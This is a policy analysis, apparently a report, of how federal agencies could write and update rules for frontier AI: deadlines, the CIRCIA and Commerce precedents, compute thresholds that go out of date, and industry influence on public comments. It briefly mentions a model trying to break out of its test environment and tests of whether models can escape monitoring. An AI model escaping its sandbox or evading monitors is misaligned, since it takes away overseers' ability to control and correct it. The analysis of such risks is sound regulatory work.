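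A deadline can speed up a rule even when the agency misses it. If a rule would ordinarily take four years, Congress allows two and the agency takes three, the public has the rule a year sooner. The title of a news article about the R Street study, *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*, therefore goes too far. The counts show only that nobody should plan on having a rule by the date in the statute.

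Congress can set a deadline for a rule and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains, penalize the agency for missing it. Congress can also provide for an unwelcome consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency is late. In 1984 it told EPA to write treatment standards for hazardous wastes, and barred companies from putting those wastes in landfills if EPA missed its dates. Industry then had its own reason to want the standards finished. The fallback in the July FRONTIER Act gives developers that expect strict minimum requirements a reason to prefer delay, because their frameworks would not have to meet any such requirements if the Under Secretary were late.

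### The cyber incident rule

The closest precedent for a rule on reporting AI incidents is the rule mandated by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law requires companies in 16 critical sectors, such as energy, water and health care, to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. But Congress left CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covers, and the duties do not apply until CISA does so in a final rule.

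CISA had two years to propose its cyber incident reporting rule and another 18 months to finish it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| Step | Required or planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | March 15, 2024 | April 4, 2024 |
| Town hall meetings | March 9 to April 2, 2026 | June 2026 |
| Final rule | October 2025, then May 2026, then September 2026 | Sent to the White House on October 1, 2026, and still there on November 10 |

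CISA asked for information in September 2022, held listening sessions that about 730 people attended, and published its proposal only 20 days after its first deadline. Most of the delay came after that, although the proposal drew only about 300 comments, according to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026).

In September 2025, a month before the final rule was due, CyberScoop (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reported that the target had moved to May 2026. CISA then decided to hold town halls on how to narrow the rule, but the department's funding lapsed before they could take place. *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reproduces a CISA notice that the final rule would probably be late again. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*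 (Mascellino, 2026) reported on November 10 that the rule was still at the White House, 13 months after the statutory deadline. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes how much of the rule was still undecided in September. The proposal would cover every company in the 16 sectors that is too big to be a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria specific to their sector. Many speakers at the town halls wanted CISA to drop the size test. Others warned that the four criteria for a reportable incident were so broad that CISA would be overwhelmed by trivial reports. The law also excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has to make a "substantially similar" report to another agency, but the proposal did not identify any existing requirement that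 would qualify. CISA's officials made few commitments and often asked speakers to suggest better wording.

Khan cites CIRCIA as a warning about the phrase "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. An AI regulator could easily get stuck in the same way when deciding, for example, whether a company must report a model that tries and fails to break out of its test environment.

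An AI rule should be easier to write in one respect, because the July FRONTIER Act would itself identify the few developers it covers, while CISA has to decide which of thousands of very different companies to cover. But CISA already existed when Congress gave it the job, knew a lot about cyberattacks, and had 42 months, about seven times as long as the FRONTIER Act would allow. It also had hundreds of critical vacancies that were still unfilled four and a half years after the law passed (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). There is no good way to tell how much the vacancies, the change of president during the rulemaking and the difficulty of the definitions each contributed to the delay.

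Each delay also gave companies another chance to argue. In October Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* suggested that companies ask for meetings at the White House, which was reviewing a final text that CISA had not made public.

### Two Commerce Department rules on AI

The federal government has also tried to write binding rules for frontier AI itself. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their work. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. BIS did not propose a rule that would make reporting a regular duty for every developer above a threshold until September 11, more than ten months after the order.

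Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), anyone planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the next six months, or to acquire a very large computing cluster, would notify BIS every quarter. BIS would then send questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that the rule would apply to between zero and 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It also planned to avoid one of the delays that worry Mark and Scher, because the White House budget office had already approved its industry surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

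Comments on the U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), closed on October 11, 2024. President Trump took office 101 days later and revoked Biden's order the same day, according to Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but never made final.

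A rule for frontier AI could hardly be much lighter than the one BIS proposed, which required companies to answer questions and had a comment period of only 30 days. BIS still could not finish it in the nearly 15 months between the order and the inauguration, whereas the survey took three months. A statute in place of the order would have protected the proposal better, because a new president cannot revoke a statute, but he could still have withdrawn the unfinished rule.

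The statute behind export controls exempts BIS from section 553, so BIS could issue the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, as an interim final rule without first proposing it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The first needed no license for advanced AI chips, the second could generally expect to get one, and the third, which included China, could expect a refusal. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that the rule also controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

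Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule had lasted 118 days when BIS announced on May 13, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the requirements would have stifled innovation, that officials would not enforce them and that a replacement would follow.

By the middle of 2026 BIS had still not removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, so a company that looked up its duties there would have found requirements the government had abandoned a year earlier. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS planned to repeal the rule formally by the end of September 2026. The replacement was also slow. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew from White House review a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg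 Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

One day later, BIS published another export rule, which added checks on who designs, makes and buys advanced chips. That rule took effect immediately and was still in force in mid-2026. The two rules probably fared differently because the new administration objected to the first and could accept the second, not because of how BIS issued them.

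A full round of notice and comment might have made the Diffusion Rule harder to abandon, since an agency normally has to go through another round to repeal a rule issued that way. But officials can weaken a rule by telling their staff not to enforce it, and courts seldom review such decisions. A president who disliked a frontier AI rule could have it weakened the same way.

### When courts accept an emergency

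Most AI safety rules would not fall under export controls, so an agency that wanted to skip prior comment would usually have to claim good cause. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), where the health department had required workers at hospitals and nursing homes that take federal money to get vaccinated against Covid-19. The department had found that acting before the winter flu season would prevent infections and deaths, and the Court thought this was specific enough. It accepted the claim even though the department had taken two months to write the rule.

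The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to federal rules, has rejected vaguer claims of urgency. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission argued that a fund for captioned telephone service might soon run out of money, but the court found too little evidence of that in the record. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), EPA had quickly allowed a manufacturer to pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke a pollution limit. The court found that the rule addressed a company's commercial problem rather than a danger to the public that would justify the hurry.

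Deadlines are a less settled reason for skipping public comment. Many courts are lenient with agencies that face one, according to *Deadlines in Administrative Law*. In *Methodist Hospital of Sacramento v. Shalala* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington excused the health department from taking comments before it changed how Medicare pays hospitals. Congress had given the department less than five months to rewrite a very complicated system and had told it to publish interim rules. But an agency cannot skip comments because of an emergency it created by waiting. In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against the traffic safety agency, which had suspended higher penalties for breaking fuel economy standards. The agency had taken no comments, arguing that the penalties were about to take effect.

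The Under Secretary's 180-day deadline would closely resemble the Medicare deadline. But the July FRONTIER Act expressly requires the Under Secretary to follow section 553, so a developer would argue that Congress wanted public comment first. That argument would be stronger if the office had spent five months getting organized and then claimed it had no time for comment.

The Under Secretary could also claim good cause on safety grounds. The health department could cite Covid-19 deaths as evidence, but an AI regulator would probably have to rely on test results. The best evidence would be tests showing that a model already on the market gave real help to someone building a weapon.

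Congress could avoid most of this litigation by letting the first rules take effect as interim final rules and making them expire after, say, two years. The expiry date would matter because agencies often leave interim final rules in place.

### An office with a clock and no budget

The July text creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions section, saying that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. It authorizes no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only limited fees. The earlier discussion draft would have given most of these duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year for three years and the power to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July text does not mention the center.

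Critics argue, probably rightly, that an office like this could not write its rules in 180 days. The Secretary would first have to find and vet an Under Secretary, who would then have to hire staff to consult developers and draft the rules. The most useful staff for a testing rule would be people who have run such tests, and many of them work for frontier developers at salaries the government cannot match on its ordinary pay scale.

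Congress normally provides money through separate spending bills, so the lack of an authorization would not necessarily leave the office with nothing, and the Secretary could lend it staff from the existing center. But the 180 days start when the bill becomes law, whether or not any money has arrived. Funding lapses also stop work without extending the deadline, as when CISA had to cancel its town halls. Congress could instead start the 180 days when the office first receives money, which would make the deadline later but give the office some chance of meeting it.

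Khan sees a similar weakness in OpenAI's blueprint. The blueprint would require the center to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if the center did not finish in time. A shortage of government evaluators would then benefit the developer.

### Drafting rules with AI

Agencies might make up for some missing staff with AI. Skerry, whose organization opposes using AI at any stage of rulemaking, describes several efforts. The Department of Transportation plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and one employee there expects rule writers to be left with proofreading. The department's general counsel said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, has worked on a tool to automate much of the regulatory process, including analyzing very large numbers of comments. The White House budget office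 has explored a more modest use, sorting comments by topic.

Gemini can draft a proposed rule in minutes, but no agency appears to have compared how long it takes to finish a rule with and without such tools. CISA's rulemaking under CIRCIA suggests that using AI to sort comments could save little time on a technical rule. A few officials could read its 300 comments in weeks, but the rule was still not final in November 2026, 31 months after it was proposed, because CISA was stuck on the definitions. AI could be more useful earlier in the process, for example to repeat an analysis that a developer had submitted or to look for evidence against it.

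AI also makes comments easier to write. Skerry reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. An agency that saves time by sorting comments with AI might lose some of that time because it has more of them to sort.

The legal risk comes from the APA's requirement that agencies give reasons for their rules. Governing for Impact, which Skerry quotes, argues that the act may plausibly require people to do some of the substantive work. An agency might have to explain how staff prompted the AI model and checked its answers, much as it already has to defend the mathematical models behind a pollution standard. It would be especially vulnerable in court if the AI overlooked a significant comment.

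Skerry thinks checking an AI-written record properly would probably take longer than having experts write it. She may well be too pessimistic, because she compares the tools to predictive text, which understates what current models can do, and checking is often quicker than writing. But the checkers would still need to understand the subject, and the new AI office might not have staff who do.

The best models for processing public comments come from the companies an AI regulator would oversee, so a developer that lost an argument over a test could ask in court whether a competitor's model had summarized its comments.

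## Whether a rule can stay current after it is issued

A regulator that met every deadline would still have to change its first testing rule before long. The law requires the same notice and comment for an amendment as for a new rule, and McGarity expects agencies that have been through the process once to leave the rule alone. But amending a rule usually takes less work than writing a new one, and agencies amend their rules often. Some changes are much easier than others, though, and Congress sometimes denies agencies the power to change the part that most needs changing.

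### How agencies revise their rules

In a February 2016 draft of their study, Wagner and colleagues followed complete regulatory programs instead of a random sample of rules. The 183 rules dated from the mid-1970s onward and covered workplace safety at OSHA, broadcasting at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and toxic air pollution limits and chemical testing requirements for manufacturers at EPA. For each rule, the team looked for every later final rule that changed, extended or removed part of it, then read the agency's explanation to learn what prompted the change.

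The agencies had revised 73 percent of the rules at least once. EPA had revised nearly 90 percent of its own, and OSHA and the FCC a little more than half of theirs. Revisions outnumbered original rules by about 2.5 to 1. Some were trivial, such as OSHA's correction of an "of" to an "or" in a table. Others were more significant than they were labeled. OSHA presented one change from "should" to "shall" as the correction of a technical error, but it apparently turned a recommendation on concrete work into a legal duty.

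So agencies do revise finished rules, but how quickly is less clear. The study counted revisions but did not record when they happened, and some of the rules had been in force for decades. A test for frontier models that was revised only two or three times in decades would be out of date most of the time.

According to the draft, agencies used formal notice and comment for only a third of the revisions and took other public input on another quarter. Its table of the main types of revision gives a higher share, 253 of 474, because it includes many air pollution rules, on which EPA usually took comments. Without those, the share is 55 of 191, or 29 percent. For most of the rest, the agencies' best legal ground for skipping notice and comment was the part of the good cause exception that covers minor changes of little public interest.

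EPA's chemical testing rules are the closest match to a rule on testing AI models. EPA revised all of them, and the table shows formal notice and comment for only two of 44 revisions. Typically a manufacturer wrote to EPA asking to change a test method, EPA agreed by letter, and the public learned of the change from an annual notice, often after the company had finished the test. In many cases EPA printed only the new wording, without the old requirement or a reason for the change. It revised its rule on chemicals called fluoroalkenes five times in six years without public comment. Each revision looked minor, but Wagner and colleagues thought the cumulative effect was significant.

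An AI regulator that worked this way could replace an obsolete test quickly. It could also agree to less demanding tests in private letters that a university laboratory would learn about a year later. Publishing each request when it arrives, with the developer's reasons, would remove much of the secrecy and take the regulator very little time.

Agencies most often gave their own reasons for revising a rule. OSHA, for example, tightened its concrete rules after a series of workplace tragedies. The next most common prompts were informal pressure from interest groups and formal petitions, and regulated companies were among the most important sources of both. General orders from presidents and Congress to look back at old rules prompted fewer than 1 percent of the revisions. A more specific order from Congress, that EPA review its air pollution standards at least every eight years, had slightly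 more effect. EPA reviewed them about once a decade, and those reviews led to a minority of the changes. The yearly review in the FRONTIER Act may therefore produce fewer amendments than its drafters hope.

Wagner and colleagues suspect that agencies tend to make the voluntary revisions that will meet the least opposition, since an agency will hesitate to reopen a rule if it expects a lawsuit. A developer is much more likely to sue over a harder test than an easier one. If that pattern held for AI, the regulator would mainly update the rules that developers found inconvenient.

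### A threshold that can only rise

Some parts of a regulatory system are set by statute, and the agency cannot change them. The July FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the text before the U.S. House of Representatives provides that the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" that number. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

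The next paragraph of the bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best captures models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances would normally call for a lower threshold. If she relied on that paragraph to lower it, she would probably lose in court, because the grant of power mentions only increases and the review every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. The most she could do is publish a finding that the threshold had become too high and hope that Congress acted.

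The bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model above the 10^26 threshold. Company size matters only once a developer meets that test. A company with $20 billion in revenue would have no obligations under the bill if all its models stayed below the threshold. With one model above it, the company would need a safety framework, but only for that model. Nobody would have to report the theft of a smaller model's weights, and the Secretary's emergency orders would not apply to that model either. Officials who thought such a model dangerous might use export controls, as they did with Fable 5 in June.

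Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The figure is directly comparable with the bill's threshold because it includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less". A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold. If so, Anthropic would be a frontier developer, but many of its models would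 be outside the law.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that relying only on a 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

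### How fast the line goes out of date

Suppose that on the day the bill becomes law, a model needs exactly 10^26 operations to reach some dangerous level of capability. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years the same capability needs

10^26 / g^t operations.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, using a statistical scale that compares models even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. That is higher than earlier estimates, such as the gain of about threefold in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

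| Time since enactment | Example of a delay that long | Operations needed at sixfold gains | Operations needed at threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | The bill's minimum wait before a new threshold applies | 4.1 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 18 months | A one-year rulemaking plus that wait | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 4 years | A slow first rule | 7.7 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match the original model after 18 months with about 7 percent of the computing power, and after four years with less than a tenth of 1 percent. Even if Congress let the Under Secretary lower the threshold, the computing power needed would fall by more than half during the 180-day wait alone. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would cover the same capability for about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or 25 months at the threefold rate.

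The four-year figures are the least reliable, because the formula assumes that gains continue at a steady rate. Gains could slow as researchers use up the easier improvements, or speed up, as McCandlish expects, once AI does more of the research on algorithms. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that one measure of OpenAI's training progress has improved four to ten times faster in 2026 than in 2022 to 2025, though its models' capabilities did not speed up by as much. The formula also assumes that every developer gets the gains at once, but a company that keeps its methods secret may stay ahead for some time. And an average measured on benchmarks may not hold for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons.

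Despite these doubts, a fixed compute threshold would still go out of date, because even the slower estimate implies that within two years the original capability will take far fewer than 10^26 operations to reach. These figures apply to the July text, and Trahan's revised bill could set the threshold differently.

Congress could still reasonably raise the line as developers train larger models if it mainly wants to watch the most capable models of the day, because nobody knows what they will be able to do. But if it wants to catch any model that can help kill 50 people, the line has to fall, unless society's defenses improve as quickly as training methods do. The July bill defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, so it needs a line that can fall.

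### Letting the threshold move by formula

Congress could write a formula into the statute that lowers the threshold by a set factor every six months, much as tax brackets rise with inflation. The regulator would not need a new rulemaking for each change, and developers could plan for the drops years in advance.

The factor is hard to choose. After four years, a line that fell sixfold each year would be 16 times lower than one that fell threefold each year. Congress could tell the Under Secretary to estimate the rate each year, but the best data would come from developers, who usually keep their training figures secret. Anthropic gave METR unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and let it publish its main conclusions, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.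 A regulator that relied on similar evidence would have trouble explaining its estimate in a public docket.

David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects to low thresholds for a different reason. In October he criticized a draft bill written by Anthropic that would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he also argued that compliance costs could give better-funded laboratories an advantage, and that leading models use about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since some leading models apparently used less than a tenth of 10^27 operations.

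A falling threshold would strengthen the rest of Sacks's objection each year, because at 8 × 10^22 the law could reach companies that nobody thinks of as frontier developers. The July bill limits this problem by requiring safety frameworks and audits only from companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. But a falling threshold would also be harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that as efficiency improves, officials have to monitor more and more computing power to notice training that reaches a given capability.

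### Testing what a model can do

A law could instead cover any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous capability, however little computing power its developer used. This comes closer to what Congress cares about. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was one of three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 in May. Radar Digital reports that, by Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 scored 137 on an Anthropic index of general capability, while OpenAI's o3, which was not on Epoch's list, scored 149. The comparison is rough because the models were tested under different conditions, but the bill would probably have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the stronger o3.

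It is hard to find a single number to put in a statute. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Loss is more closely related to capability than the number of operations. But Kaplan points out that it does not reflect what a model learns afterwards. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. He also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with evidence of whether they can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building the next models. It would also let independent evaluators into the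 companies.

The main objection is that the tests go out of date too. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months, and evaluators at METR reached a similar conclusion about tests of AI research ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If the statute or a rule named the tests, the regulator would again have to amend them through notice and comment. Goal-based rules, or verifiers who can update their own tests, would avoid some of those amendments, but only for models the law already covers.

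If the law covered models based on their test results, a developer would not know whether it applied until the model had been trained and tested, but the duties that protect model weights from theft need to begin earlier. A developer might also test poorly in the hope of staying below the threshold. The number of operations used in training is a bad measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it in advance and an auditor can check it.

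### Covering companies instead of models

Congress could also drop the compute threshold for the largest developers and cover every general-purpose model they build. The July bill already contains a company test based on revenue and AI spending. If that test alone defined a large frontier developer, an efficient model from Anthropic or OpenAI would remain covered no matter how few operations it took to train, and the definition would need little updating except for inflation.

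Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI, says it focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A direct test of company size would fit that aim better than a test whose result depends on how efficiently a large company trains its models. California faces a similar choice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years, and warns that acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies. A company-size test seems less likely to entrench ineffective policy than a threshold tied to one generation of training methods.

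Some proposals regulate all of a company's computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have each company log all its computing work and publish audited totals, so that outsiders could see how much went to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent, with 51 percent of computing power serving customers. Officials would not need to decide which training run counted. But Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

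A rule that covered companies would place some burden on harmless products, such as a small translation model from a large developer. A low compute floor, perhaps 10^24 operations, would exclude most of these. An outdated floor would matter much less, since it would only determine which models from a few large companies were too small to cover.

A more serious objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Combined with sixfold gains in training methods, this cuts the cost of a given capability nearly eightfold every year. A training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $64 million in a year and $8 million in two. Even after paying for staff and experiments, a developer could reach today's frontier for far less than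 $1 billion.

Congress could catch such a company by keeping a compute threshold for everyone else and letting the Commerce Department add a particular model by order when tests showed a dangerous capability. The department could issue such an order within days, but it would have to know that the model existed. A small developer that had never had to report to the government might not have told anyone.

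## Whose comments shape federal rules

An agency writing or revising a rule has to decide whose evidence to act on. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that firms will often win these decisions simply because they supply most of the information. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on ordinary federal rules by recording who contacts an agency, what they ask for, and what the agency then changes.

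### Who takes part

The 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution that took an average of five and a half years also show who takes part in rulemaking. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed them from the first recorded meetings to the later amendments. Each rule limited emissions from one industry, such as boat building or coke production. EPA had to find the cleanest plants in the industry, work out what their equipment could achieve, and set a numerical limit based on the result. An AI regulator would have a similar task if it based its minimum requirements on the practices of the most careful developers.

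Agencies generally don't have to record the contacts they have with outsiders before publishing a proposal, but EPA listed many of these contacts in the dockets for these rules. Law students classified each listed contact by date, type and sender.

| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 84 informal contacts per rule | 0.7 informal contacts per rule |
| Comment period | 35 comments per rule | 2.4 comments per rule |
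| After the final rule | Challenged 9 rules alone | Challenged 4 rules alone |

EPA also exchanged an average of 86 written communications per rule with companies it had formally asked for information. Wagner and colleagues say that industry had at least 170 informal contacts for each one from a public interest group, although the averages they report work out to about 120. Either way, public interest groups had almost no contact with EPA while it was drafting its proposals. State regulators had somewhat more, with nine contacts per rule.

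Once the comment period opened, industry commented on every rule and public interest groups on 48 percent of them. Industry sent 81 percent of the comments and the groups sent 4 percent. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found a smaller gap across 40 low-profile rules from four agencies, with business sending 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups about 6 percent. Cary Coglianese found that businesses took part in 96 percent of 25 significant EPA rules from 1989 to 1991, and national environmental groups in 44 percent.

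Industry and the states commented more on the important air toxics rules, those that would cost over $100 million a year, but public interest groups did not. Frontier AI rules may attract more balanced participation than air toxics rules because AI is often in the news and some nonprofits already employ people who test models.

The groups had also influenced these rules by suing EPA over missed deadlines. EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders that followed such suits, and Wagner and colleagues expect that public interest groups brought nearly all of the suits. A deadline suit costs little to bring, because the group has to prove only that the law set a date and that EPA missed it. After forcing EPA to act, the groups mostly left it to work out the rules' content with industry. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the hurry made EPA even more dependent on the companies for information.

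Companies also had more chances to press their case after EPA finished a rule. EPA revised 63 of the 90 rules at least once, averaging five revisions each, mostly without notice and comment. Industry and public interest groups both challenged seven rules that are not in the table. In his own study, Coglianese found that 44 percent of significant hazardous waste rules were challenged. About half of those disputes ended in a settlement, usually negotiated with industry alone.

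One of his examples is a rule on wood preserving. The proposal drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active in the rulemaking but did not join the lawsuit, which later undid some of what they had won. Settlement talks are confidential, and an agency can settle by changing its guidance without changing the text of the rule. A developer that lost an argument about a safety test in the docket could therefore get its way in a private settlement, and a university laboratory that had argued the other side might never find out.

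### Whose requests agencies grant

Tran and colleagues note that early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. One of them, Marissa Golden's 1998 study, compared the comments on a small set of rules with the final versions. Golden found that agencies resisted major changes and that, when they did change something, they tended to side with commenters who supported the proposal. The agencies may have been independent, but the same pattern would be expected if some firms had shaped the proposals in advance and then written in to support them.

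Yackee and Yackee reached the opposite conclusion in 2006. They studied 40 rules, more than Golden did, and found that changes between the proposed and final versions tended to favor business. But they chose rules that attracted little public attention, and business probably has the most influence when few others are watching, so the result may not apply to a prominent rule on frontier models.

For the air toxics study, students classified EPA's published replies to significant comments by whether each comment sought a weaker or a stronger rule and whether EPA agreed. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA made changes on an average of 13. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. It also made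 more weakening changes when industry sent more comments (correlation 0.56).

The general direction of these figures is believable, but the exact percentages are less reliable. EPA usually did not say who had made a comment, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry and requests to strengthen it came from public interest groups. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. The students who classified the replies also often disagreed with one another. On changes that favored public interest groups, their agreement score fell to 0.36, and the researchers consider anything well below 0.75 weak.

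Some of the tilt may come from the law rather than from officials' sympathies. Under the logical outgrowth test, an agency can drop a proposed requirement with little risk but may have to start over to add one. If a laboratory points out that an AI regulator has left out an important test, adding it would therefore be riskier than dropping a test already proposed. The regulator could reduce this problem by proposing more tests than it expects to keep, or by inviting comments on several versions of a test.

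Firms may also do well because they send what officials find useful. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, studied high-profile rules and found that agencies made a change more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording. Agencies agreed to substantive requests much less often. They answered comments about a rule's legal basis at length but rarely changed the policy in response.

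Kinnard compared the influence of a comment's quality and its sender's power more directly, using comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. In its final rules, the commission paid more attention to higher-quality comments, and it was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to other members. This is encouraging for small laboratories with good evidence, though members of Congress get a hearing more easily than laboratories do.

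### What agencies do with comments

An agency can respond to a comment without adopting its proposal. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarize the results, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will hold up in court while keeping control of the policy.

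Agencies have good legal reason to reply to significant comments. Levin (2025) explains that for decades courts looked at an agency's replies only as part of deciding whether the rule was arbitrary. Then in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described replying to significant comments as a procedural duty under the APA. So a ten-page answer to a developer's objections may show only that the agency's lawyers expect the developer to sue.

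*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest collection of federal comments so far. It contains 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. The researchers used language models to split proposals into provisions, comments into claims, and agencies' discussions of the comments into replies. Software then matched the claims to the provisions they addressed, to the replies, and to the text of the final rule. The researchers tested the matching on the FCC's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules, in which the agency had cited particular comments. The software found 88 percent of about 1,200 known matches.

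The evidence is narrower than the total of 42.3 million comments suggests. About 30.6 million of them went to the FCC, and Spangher and colleagues have not yet matched those to rules. Their findings on replies and wording rest on about 8.3 million comments with readable text from the government's main comment site. One matching step also performed very badly in tests at six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the auto safety agency, although the researchers had few known matches to test there.

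Researchers could link about 18 percent of comments to a reply from the agency. If near-identical comments count as one, the share varies between agencies from 27 to 87 percent, and EPA is close to the bottom at 28 percent. The rate depends heavily on which comments are counted, so it is hard to interpret without that information. In a subset of 558 rulemakings, agencies replied to 6.5 percent of all comments, 17 percent of the longer ones that were not form letters, and 54 percent of the distinct comments that addressed a specific provision.

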